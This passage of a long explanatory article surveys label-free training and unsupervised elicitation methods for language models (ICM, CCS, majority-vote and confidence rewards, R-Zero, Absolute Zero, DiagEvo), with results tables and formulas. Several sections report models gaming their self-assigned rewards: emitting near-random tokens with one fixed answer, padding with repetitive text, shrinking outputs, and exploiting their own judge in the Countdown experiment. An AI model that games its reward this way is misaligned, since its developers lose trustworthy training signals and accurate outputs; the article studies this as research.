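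Moral questions show why that check matters. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to three sets of moral judgements. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement ran a version of the method on everyday dilemmas and found that the labels separated restraint and self-care from assertiveness and duty. This division is consistent, but it doesn't establish which choice is right.

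### Three harder tests

Most benchmarks for these methods have about as many true claims as false ones, contain no pattern more prominent than truth, and ask only questions with definite answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, and compared it with CCS and several other classifiers. None of the methods let the model reason before answering.

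Each GSM8K problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a statement that a professor agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

Natural patterns also caused problems. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When it asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method's labels matched the comments' toxicity about as well as, or better than, their explicitness.

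Developers who want to detect malicious code will have mostly safe examples, so their training data will be unbalanced. The blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested methods on sequences of computer commands, measuring how often each method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Results were already poor with balanced data, which the post attributes partly to distracting features such as length.

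Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On GSM8K, CCS did as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong, which surprised the team, but clearly worse when all were right.

The last dataset mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, which have no definite answer. A good method would give the mathematics confident scores and the opinions scores near the middle. The team measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, where 100% is ideal and 50% means the method treated both kinds of claim alike. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%. CCS learned to tell mathematics from politics, while bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

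### Adding easy examples with known answers

Researchers use the term easy-to-hard generalisation for the approach that brought no benefit on the hardest chess puzzles, which is to train only on easy questions with correct labels. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well it works by accuracy on hard questions:

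$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

If a model scores 50% without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy questions deliver 8 of the 10 points gained from the hard ones, or 80%. This measure starts from the strong model's own untrained accuracy, unlike the "performance gap recovered" measure in the weak-to-strong experiments. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100% on school science, university subjects, trivia and mathematics, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Easy questions can even be the better choice, because they cost less to label and their labels contain fewer mistakes.

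The team also saw signs that the benefit shrinks when the test questions are much harder than the training questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) confirmed this with ten levels of difficulty on six benchmarks. Training on hard questions doesn't avoid the problem, since both that study and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that models also have difficulty generalizing from hard questions to easy ones. This matters because developers most need the method for questions much harder than any they can label.

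Canavan and colleagues trained one classifier only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 0.87 at detecting malicious commands, far above the unsupervised methods. Imbalance in the command data couldn't affect it because it wasn't trained on that data. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67, and like the other methods, it was wrongly influenced by political leaning and overconfident about political opinions.

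The team also tried two ways of making unsupervised methods more reliable. The first was to train a classifier on both the CCS objective and the easy labelled examples. The second was to combine up to 256 classifiers, in case some of them tracked truth even though the most prominent one did not, and to weight each by its agreement with the rest or its performance on the easy examples. Some of these combinations were the only methods that classified political statements by accuracy instead of leaning, but they failed on the online comments. No technique did well on all three challenges.

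As with the weak-to-strong methods, a developer without correct answers would miss these failures. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect when AI systems break the law in ways people wouldn't notice.

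## Majority votes and confidence as the reward

ICM looks for labels that fit together across different questions. An older method has the model answer a single question repeatedly and uses the most common answer as the label. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used this method to train a model with 540 billion parameters without giving it the correct answers. They fine-tuned the model on its own written solutions that reached the most common answer to each question. Accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, and accuracy on tests of reading, science and logical inference rose by 4 to 5 points. Training on the written reasoning, not just the final answers, was critical to the improvement.

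In this experiment, the original model supplied all the labels. Later researchers repeated the vote after every update so that the labels could improve as the model did. This brought gains close to those from training with correct answers, but longer runs often led models to give wrong answers with high confidence.

### Voting on the test questions

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses the agreement reward described at the start. A solution gets 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise. The model trains on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers, and takes a new majority vote after each update.

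Some of the rewards can be right even when the vote is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and of eight solutions, three give 15, one gives 12, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. Since 15 wins the vote, the three solutions that give it get a reward of 1 and the other five get a 0. The 0s for the four other wrong answers are correct, but the other four rewards are not, so half of the rewards are right. If all eight solutions later give 15, they all get a 1, and every reward is wrong.

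Voting also ignores the size of the majority, so an answer with nine of 16 votes becomes the label just as one with all 16 does. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the correct answer is often not the most common one on hard problems, where the majority may share a systematic error.

### Rewarding confidence

Other methods reward the model for being sure of what it writes. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, let $\pi_t$ be the model's probability distribution over the next token at position $t$. Four common rewards are

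$$r_{\text{self-certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, \pi_t), \qquad r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\pi_t)$$

$$r_{\text{log-probability}} = \frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad r_{\text{probability}} = \pi(y \mid x)$$

Self-certainty measures how far each $\pi_t$ is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability. The entropy $H(\pi_t) = -\sum_v \pi_t(v) \log \pi_t(v)$ is highest when all tokens are equally likely. With only two possible tokens, going from a 50–50 split to 90–10 would raise the self-certainty reward from 0 to 0.51 and the entropy reward from −0.69 to −0.33.

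*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds of reward with ordinary RLVR on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The table gives the models' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.4 | 3.8 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| Correct answers | 33.8 | 57.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 |
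| Majority votes | 0.0 | 53.6 | 63.8 | 73.6 |
| Self-certainty | 20.8 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 72.2 |

On competition mathematics, both label-free rewards brought the 7B model's score within two points of the score it reached when trained with correct answers. Results were weaker in other areas. On the science questions of GPQA, training with correct answers raised the model's score by 10 points, while majority votes raised it by less than 4 and self-certainty did not raise it.

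The smallest model, at 0.5B parameters, collapsed when it trained on majority votes. Early in training, its attempts at a problem often included no correct answer, so no vote could pick one. Roy and colleagues avoided the collapse by starting with easy problems and skipping any problem on which no two answers agreed. The model then reached 32.8%, close to its result when trained with correct answers.

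### Why the leading answer takes over

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, given at the start, multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Since $r$ is 1 for the leading answer and 0 for the rest, a fully optimised round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If its share of the responses was $p$, its new share $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

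Suppose a model predicts that a new drug is safe for the liver in 40% of its responses, and this is its most common answer. With $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.7. Its share rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three, whether or not the drug is safe.

Confidence rewards have a similar effect. When the reward is the average log-probability, a fully optimised round raises the probability of each response to a power greater than 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two equally long responses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the power is 2, their new probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31.

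This calculation uses each round's result as the reference policy for the next. If the original model remained the reference, the penalty would hold the share at 0.64. In practice, developers use a much weaker penalty or none. He and colleagues used none in their standard runs, and found that adding one with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Under the formula, that penalty lets the odds grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, so it could hardly have stopped the leading answer from dominating.

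### What the convergence theorem assumes

He et al. prove a general version of this result. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the leading answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. Under these assumptions, the share converges to 1, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step. The final policy gives only responses with the leading answer, in the same proportions as the original model did.

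The second assumption is too weak for this conclusion. A share that goes from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, rising by half as much each time, increases forever but never passes 0.60. The proof in the appendix therefore uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to that round's optimum. Near the end, each step then multiplies the gap by at most about

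$$1 - \eta_{\min}\big(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 0.37 for full updates, which matches the stated rate, but 0.94 for updates that go a tenth of the way. Real training takes small steps, so the theorem is a better guide to where the share ends up than to how fast it gets there.

The assumption that the leading answer never changes is less safe with fewer samples per vote. He and colleagues tested it on four problems with 1,024 samples per vote. The leading answers never lost the lead, and their shares rose from 7–15% at the start to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps. Their normal training used only eight samples per vote. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less likely answer wins a vote of eight about 17% of the time and ties another 23%. A run of such votes early in training could put either a wrong answer or the right one in the lead. *On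 the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the lack of a formal framework for when these labels are reliable is holding back the design of better methods.

The theorem also covers only some of the rewards. He et al. sketch a proof for entropy and probability rewards but say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis, because a less likely response can earn a higher self-certainty reward.

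### Sharpening without new information

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) call this process sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They point out that self-improvement can't create information the model doesn't already have, but it can make a model more useful because many models judge answers better than they generate them. Without sharpening, a user has to generate many samples to find a good answer. Sharpening does this computation once, during training, so that a single sample is usually good enough. In their analysis, no method has a better worst case than fine-tuning on the responses a model judges best, provided that the original model produces good responses often enough. Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid this condition because the model explores new responses as it trains.

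If sharpening acted on each problem separately, final accuracy would equal the share of problems for which the model's most common answer was right at the start. In practice, accuracy has gone both above and below this level.

Accuracy rose above that of the initial majority vote when He and colleagues ran TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. Before training, majority votes over 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right 50.8% of the time. After 100 passes over the problems, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. For a smaller model, the corresponding figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. The larger gain amounts to only about five problems, but it is more than sharpening each problem separately could produce. Training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others, so a method the model already used on some problems may have spread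 to the rest and changed their majority votes. That would not contradict Huang, Block and colleagues, because the model already had the method.

### Early gains, then collapse

Longer training on more problems pushed accuracy far below the starting level. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on other problems. Accuracy peaked at about twice its starting level. With two of the collections, the peak matched that of training with correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept improving it slowly.

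As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward jumped. For every problem, the collapsed model wrote a string of nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer. Shafayat and colleagues explain that giving the same answer to every problem maximizes this reward, since all the samples agree. The convergence theorem does not predict this outcome because, under the theorem, each problem keeps its own leading answer.

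He and colleagues studied the collapse in more detail with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also on DAPO. At first, majority-vote training matched or slightly exceeded training with correct answers on three competition tests. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The team varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Taking more samples made each vote more reliable, but the model collapsed sooner, within 220 steps with 16 samples and within 180 with 32. Even with the most stable combination of settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

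The five rewards that the team compared failed in three ways:

- **Slow decline.** With majority votes and self-certainty, accuracy fell gradually, and neither reward led to collapse within the first pass over the data.
- **Very short answers.** The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.35, while 100 such tokens give 0.00003, so the model learned to write very little.
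- **Repetition.** The entropy and log-probability rewards are averages over tokens, so a model can raise them by adding predictable text. If ten tokens have a probability of 0.9 each, the log-probability reward is −0.11. Adding 90 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 raises it to −0.02.

He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable with intrinsic rewards, but their experiments show only that it is common. With self-certainty as the reward, training stayed stable for every number of samples they tried, though the model improved little. A Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning also did not collapse during its run with majority votes.

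### One problem, 32 problems and 17,000

He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, using the log-probability reward. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its most likely answer, and whether that answer was right or wrong didn't change. On the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. These results are close to what the theorem predicts.

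Training on one problem could also help with another. The team chose six problems on which the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, and trained the model on each one separately. In every case, its answers to the same two other problems changed from wrong to right. Both had also changed this way in the first experiment, so the model was already close to solving them. The result shows that sharpening can carry over between problems, but not how often it helps.

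Whether training stayed stable depended heavily on the number of problems. He and colleagues ran 600 training steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 and 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. Repetition alone can't explain the collapse, since the stable 32-problem run repeated each problem hundreds of times. The policy moved about twice as far from the original model with 512 problems as with 32. The researchers suspect that the model can fit a few problems through small, local changes to its weights, while fitting a large set changes its behaviour everywhere.

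In one test, the team selected 32 problems for which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and made up more than 40% of the answers. In the first training steps, one or two of the majority votes were right, and after 100 steps none were. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and another competition test still rose.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

These gains can't have come from correct labels, because there were almost none. According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026), *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen-Math models can improve even when the rewards are random, so some label-free gains may reflect surface properties of the responses. One such property may be the format of the answer. In the experiments of Roy and colleagues, the untrained 1.5B model scored only 3.8% on MATH-500, less than the 0.5B model,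 even though it solved 55% of the problems in GSM8K, which are easier. Majority-vote training raised its MATH-500 score to 53.6%. The model seems more likely to have learned to present its answers properly than to have learned so much mathematics from its own votes.

Gorbett and Shirazi measured such an effect on open-ended requests. They rewarded a small Qwen model for writing text to which a second model assigned high probability. The trained model won 70% of comparisons with its untrained version when they used the best second model, and 55.8% when the second model had random weights. Nearly 6 of the 20 points above an even split therefore did not depend on anything the second model had learned.

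He and colleagues report no run with random rewards on their 32 problems, so it isn't clear how much of the gain the wrong votes produced. All their tests with few problems used Qwen models, which were also more stable than others in their comparisons. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed within 40 steps, while the much smaller base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed within about 200. Within a family, the larger model sometimes collapsed sooner. For example, Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards. Success with one Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another model.

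### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. Problems share the network's weights, so training can strengthen a bias that affects all of them, such as a preference for a certain number. In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of + on problem $i$ are

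$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, $v$ affects every problem, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shared effect. If the model gives + with probability $p$ and each vote uses three samples, the average push towards + is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Suppose the model gives + a probability of 60% on half of the problems and − a probability of 60% on the other half. The pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, and they cancel in $v$. Suppose a small random bias then adds two percentage points to the probability of + on every problem. The problems that favour + are now at 62% and their push is 0.057. The others give + a probability of 42% and their push is −0.039. The net push is towards +, which strengthens the bias. If the model instead starts out 90% sure of its answers, a bias of one percentage point towards + changes the pushes to 0.067 and −0.076, which weakens the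 bias. The effect switches from strengthening to weakening when the model is about 79% sure.

The outcome is a race. As the model sharpens each answer, the problems become confident enough to resist the shared bias. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, whereas $v$ receives a contribution from every problem. More problems therefore mean slower sharpening and more time for the bias to grow. The critical number of problems is approximately

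$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \,\ln\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias, $a$ is the initial strength of the model's preferences, in log-odds, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest possible push. Above $N_c$, every problem ends up with the same answer.

In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and initial preferences of 62%, the threshold was 536 problems. This is close to the threshold He and colleagues found, but it depends on Ding's choice of $\lambda$. Other values gave thresholds between 60 and 5,750 problems. In runs that collapsed, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward rose to almost 1.

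Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to identify which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. One version had a built-in symmetry that prevented a shared bias towards either answer. It never collapsed, but adding the shared bias back caused collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism in this network. Forecasts of collapse based on the untrained network's weights were right in 71% of cases, no more often than if Ding had always predicted collapse. One network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

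### Stopping early and training on small sets

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with correct answers to decide when to stop. This takes far fewer labels than ordinary RLVR, but it still needs some. Without labels, a developer could watch for a jump in the reward or in the KL divergence from the original model, both of which came with the collapse on DAPO. Accuracy is already falling when these signs appear, so they would be better for deciding to go back to an earlier version of the model than for finding its peak accuracy.

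He and colleagues use the time of collapse to choose between models. They define a model's collapse step as the point at which fewer than 1% of its majority-vote rewards match the true rewards. Among seven models, those that collapsed later improved more when trained with correct answers. Measuring the collapse step took less than a fifth of the computation of the full training runs. They say this measurement needs no correct answers, but their definition requires them because it compares each reward with the true one.

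Another option is to train only on small sets. A model trained with TTRL on the 40 problems of a 2023 competition did not collapse, and its accuracy rose on both those problems and AIME 2024. TTRL was designed to adapt a model to a particular test, so this use suits it. It is less clear what would happen to a model that adapted to one small set after another, since it would eventually have trained on many problems.

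Some methods try to catch wrong votes before they become rewards. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. A wrong answer still passes this threshold if agreement on it is strong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with outside tools, which can correct a popular wrong answer, but only on questions that a tool can check.

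### Buying labels for the right problems

A developer can also pay for a few correct answers. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that wrong votes cause the collapse, since training became stable when they used correct answers to remove the wrong pseudo-labels. They then asked which problems to label if the budget covers only 20% of them.

A label is most useful when it changes the training signal most. Training depends on each response's advantage, which here is its reward minus the average for its problem, divided by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by the distance between the advantages under the majority vote and those under the correct answer. Suppose a model's four answers to a problem are 15, 15, 15 and 12, so the majority vote is 15. If the correct answer is 12, the label reverses the sign of all four advantages,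 a distance of 4, and also gives the model a correct solution to learn from. If the correct answer is 9, which no response gave, every true advantage is zero and the distance is only 2.

The developer can't calculate this distance before buying the label, so the team's method, CARE, trains two small classifiers on the labels it has already bought. The first estimates whether a vote is right, using signals such as the spread of answers, the length of the responses and the model's internal activations. CARE trains the model on the votes that look most reliable. The second classifier estimates how much a label would change the training signal for each remaining problem. CARE buys labels for the problems with the highest estimates and drops the others.

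| Average accuracy on six mathematics tests (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, with labels for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with labels for a chosen 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Labels for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labeling a random 20% of problems brought almost no benefit, because wrong majority votes on the other 80% still caused collapse. Labeling the problems with the most spread-out answers instead didn't help much either. Training on the labels alone worked better than combining them with all the votes. With CARE, the 8B model came within a point of its result with every problem labeled. The method's stated goal is the accuracy of the best version reached during training, and finding that version takes more labels.

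These results weaken the case for doing without labels entirely, but they show that a developer may need far fewer of them. The method still needs someone who can supply the correct answers to the chosen problems, and the problems on which the model is least reliable may also be the most expensive to label.

### What rewarded the model in the Countdown experiment

He and colleagues support their case for external rewards with an experiment on Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as 25 + 7 × 3. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. The models wrote expressions, then judged them against a list of checks, such as whether the expression used each number exactly once. This self-verification led to much higher accuracy than the log-probability reward.

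The paper's description of the reward is ambiguous. It says in one place that the team used a program with the true scoring rule "for reward score computation", and in another that the reward used during training was the model's own verdict. The results fit the second reading. A program that checked the arithmetic would have been right every time, but the share of correct rewards fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge, and then recovered to somewhat above half. The program probably served only to measure accuracy and to train a separate model for comparison.

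If so, the reward was intrinsic by the team's definition, since it came entirely from the model's outputs. In that case, the experiment shows that a model can learn from its own verdicts when checking is much easier than solving. It doesn't test an independent check such as a compiler or proof checker. The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The base version of the 1.7B model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions learned with both and improved from just above 60% to more than 80%.

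## Models that write their own training problems

Majority votes and confidence rewards replace reference answers, but the model still needs questions, which people supplied in those experiments. A fixed set of questions also becomes less useful during training, because the model learns nothing from a question once all its attempts earn the same reward. Since 2025, several teams have therefore trained models to write the questions. A proposer writes a question and a solver tries to answer it. The proposer earns a reward when the question is neither too easy nor too hard for the solver, so the questions should get harder as the solver improves.

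Estimating a question's difficulty from the solver's attempts is easier than finding the right answer. R-Zero uses the solver's most common answer, while Absolute Zero asks about computer programs and runs them to get the answers.

### Questions that split the vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of a pretrained model, one to write mathematics questions and one to solve them. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label, the proposer's reward is

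$$r = 1 - 2\,\big|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when half of the answers match and 0 when they all do.

Suppose the proposer writes a question asking how many two-digit numbers are divisible by both 4 and 6. In ten attempts, the solver answers 8 five times, 4 three times and 9 twice. Half of the answers match the most common one, so the proposer earns the full reward. If nine had matched, it would have earned 0.2. After updating the proposer, the team uses it to generate 8,000 questions and keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match. The example passes this filter, so the solver trains on it, earning 1 for each new attempt whose final answer is 8 and 0 for any other. The next round starts with the updated solver.

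The correct answer is 8. But if the solver had answered 4 five times and 8 three times, the proposer would have earned the same reward, the question would have passed the filter, and the solver would have trained on the wrong answer.

The *R-Zero* project page gives average scores on seven mathematics tests after each round:

| Average accuracy (%) | Before training | Questions from an untrained proposer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
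|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. For the 8B model, questions from an untrained proposer produced almost half of the gain, and the rest came from teaching the proposer to find the right difficulty. Two OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, gained 2 to 3 points. A fourth round lowered the 4B model's score to 46.5%, and a 0.6B model peaked after the first round.

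VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, judged against a stronger model's answers. The design makes such a decline likely, because the proposer is meant to produce questions that the solver answers inconsistently, and a vote is least reliable on those questions.

### Answers from running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model play both roles. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python computes the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. Suppose the model writes this program with the input `[2, 3, 9, 10]`:

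```
def f(xs):
    return sum(x for x in xs if x % 3 == 0)
```

Python returns 12, the sum of the numbers divisible by 3. The system can turn this into three kinds of task:

- The solver sees the program and the input, and has to predict 12.
- The solver sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that gives 12. Python runs the program on the solver's input, so `[12]` also counts as correct.
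- The solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests the solver's program on further inputs that the solver hasn't seen.

If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the proposer earns $1 - s$, or nothing if $s$ is 0 or 1. For example, the proposer earns 0.75 if the solver predicts the output correctly in two of eight attempts. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Python computes the answers to these tasks, so they are correct however rarely the solver finds them, whereas in R-Zero a question with so little agreement among the solver's answers would often be badly posed or have the wrong pseudo-label.

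The model trained continuously instead of in separate rounds, starting from one trivial program that returns its input. The main experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and its coding version. The coding version's average rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. Larger coding models gained more (5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion), but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2.

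Absolute Zero keeps its answers reliable by restricting its problems to short programs that always give the same output for the same input. R-Zero trains on mathematics problems, and some of its training answers are wrong. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, R-Zero still beat Absolute Zero on mathematics by about three points with the 4B model and one point with the 8B model.

Two related systems each change one part of the design. *Self-Questioning Language Models* gives the proposer a topic to write about. *Language Self-Play* uses a model's own assessment as the reward, which can also score open-ended requests where no two answers match.

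### Practising particular mistakes

A question can have the right difficulty and still teach the solver little. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, observed that self-written questions can gain story text without testing anything new. Their method, DiagEvo, chooses questions based on the solver's mistakes.

A separate language model compares a solution that missed the pseudo-label with one that reached it, and looks for the first difference in the reasoning. In one case, the solver had to solve

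$$\log_2(x-1) + \log_2(x-5) = 3$$

Both solutions reached the candidates $3 \pm 2\sqrt{3}$, but only one included the check that $x$ must be greater than 5, which rules out $3 - 2\sqrt{3}$. DiagEvo recorded the missing check as a recurring mistake and had the proposer write other questions that require it. One asked for the sum of the solutions to $\sqrt{x+6} = x$. Squaring gives 3 and −2, but only 3 satisfies the original equation. Average agreement among the solver's answers to such questions rose from 48% to 75%. DiagEvo stops targeting a mistake when agreement reaches 70%, though a solver that consistently repeated the mistake would also meet this threshold.

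The proposer writes the remaining questions freely. DiagEvo also drops a question unless the leading answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, so a vote of five to three just passes.

Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on nine tests rose from 50.0% to 57.4%, compared with 53.8% for R-Zero. One comparison kept the vote rule and changed only the questions, which best isolates their effect. On mathematics, the full method scored 72.3%, compared with 69.5% for free questions alone and 70.1% for targeted questions alone. The full method's accuracy still peaked after the fifth round and then fell, but accuracy with free questions alone peaked after the third.

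Better questions also kept the votes more accurate. Wei and colleagues checked the votes against human-verified answers. Without targeting or the runner-up rule, vote accuracy fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth. On the same fifth-round questions, a solver trained with targeting reached 72%, and one trained with both reached 75%. The drop was therefore partly due to what the solver had learned in earlier rounds, not only to harder questions.

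DiagEvo had more outside help than R-Zero's basic loop. The diagnosing model had already learned to follow instructions, and the team used 600 labelled questions to choose settings and decide which version of each model to keep. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead gives the proposer a few human-labelled examples. With the 8B model, it reports a mathematics score 3.0 points above R-Zero's.

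### A teacher that sees the proposed answer

R-Zero reduces each solution to a reward of 1 or 0. On-Policy Self-Training, which Sick and colleagues published in October 2026, gives the model feedback on every token. It starts from topic names such as "college mathematics". For each topic, the model writes a question, a worked solution and an answer, and then filters them in two steps:

1. The model solves the question again without seeing its earlier solution, then solves a paraphrase. Both answers must match the original one.
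2. The student, the copy of the model in training, answers the question several times. If every answer matches, the question is too easy and the system discards it.

The student then writes a solution from the question alone. A teacher, whose prompt also contains the worked solution and proposed answer, assigns probabilities to the next token at each position in the student's solution. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Suppose the student has written "a number divisible by both 4 and 6 must be divisible by" and gives "24" a probability of 0.6 and "12" a probability of 0.3. The teacher has a worked solution whose final answer is 8, so it might give "12" a probability of 0.9. The student learns which step to change, whereas a reward of 0 would indicate only that the final answer was wrong.

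The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. After each training step, its weights $\phi$ move a small distance towards the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.95\,\phi + 0.05\,\theta$$

The teacher's weights are an average of the student's weights over roughly the last 20 steps, so one bad batch has little effect. When the teacher instead copied the student's latest weights, almost all of the benefit disappeared.

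Gemma 4 E2B's MMLU accuracy rose from 37.5% to 47.7% when it answered without reasoning first, which is the 10.2-point gain mentioned earlier. When it could reason first, it gained 1.2 points on MMLU and 8.2 on GSM8K. Averaged over the tests without reasoning, the method achieved 88% of the gain from the same kind of training with human-written questions and solutions. MMLU accuracy peaked after seven rounds, then settled about 1.5 points lower, with no collapse up to round 20. The team reported the settings with the best MMLU scores, so the 10.2-point gain may be slightly overstated.

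MMLU scores rose by 3.1 points in a control where the teacher saw no extra information, and by 2.7 points when it saw the solution to a different question on the same topic. They rose by 7.1 points when the teacher saw only the proposed answer and by 8.3 when it saw only the worked solution. About a quarter of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on information about the question. Sick and colleagues suspect that this part comes from learning from an averaged copy of the model.

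They also switched off the filters and replaced 75% of the proposed answers with wrong ones. The model still finished 3.3 points above its starting score, while a model trained to imitate the same answers finished 4.4 points below. The first model gained about as much with no extra information, so the experiment shows that the wrong answers did little damage, but not that the model learned much from the remaining correct ones.

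Training sometimes weakened skills outside the chosen topics. After the model trained on topics from three tests together, its MATH-500 score fell from 56.5% to 51.6%. The topic names, which people chose to match the tests, therefore provide some guidance.

### The gap to correct answers

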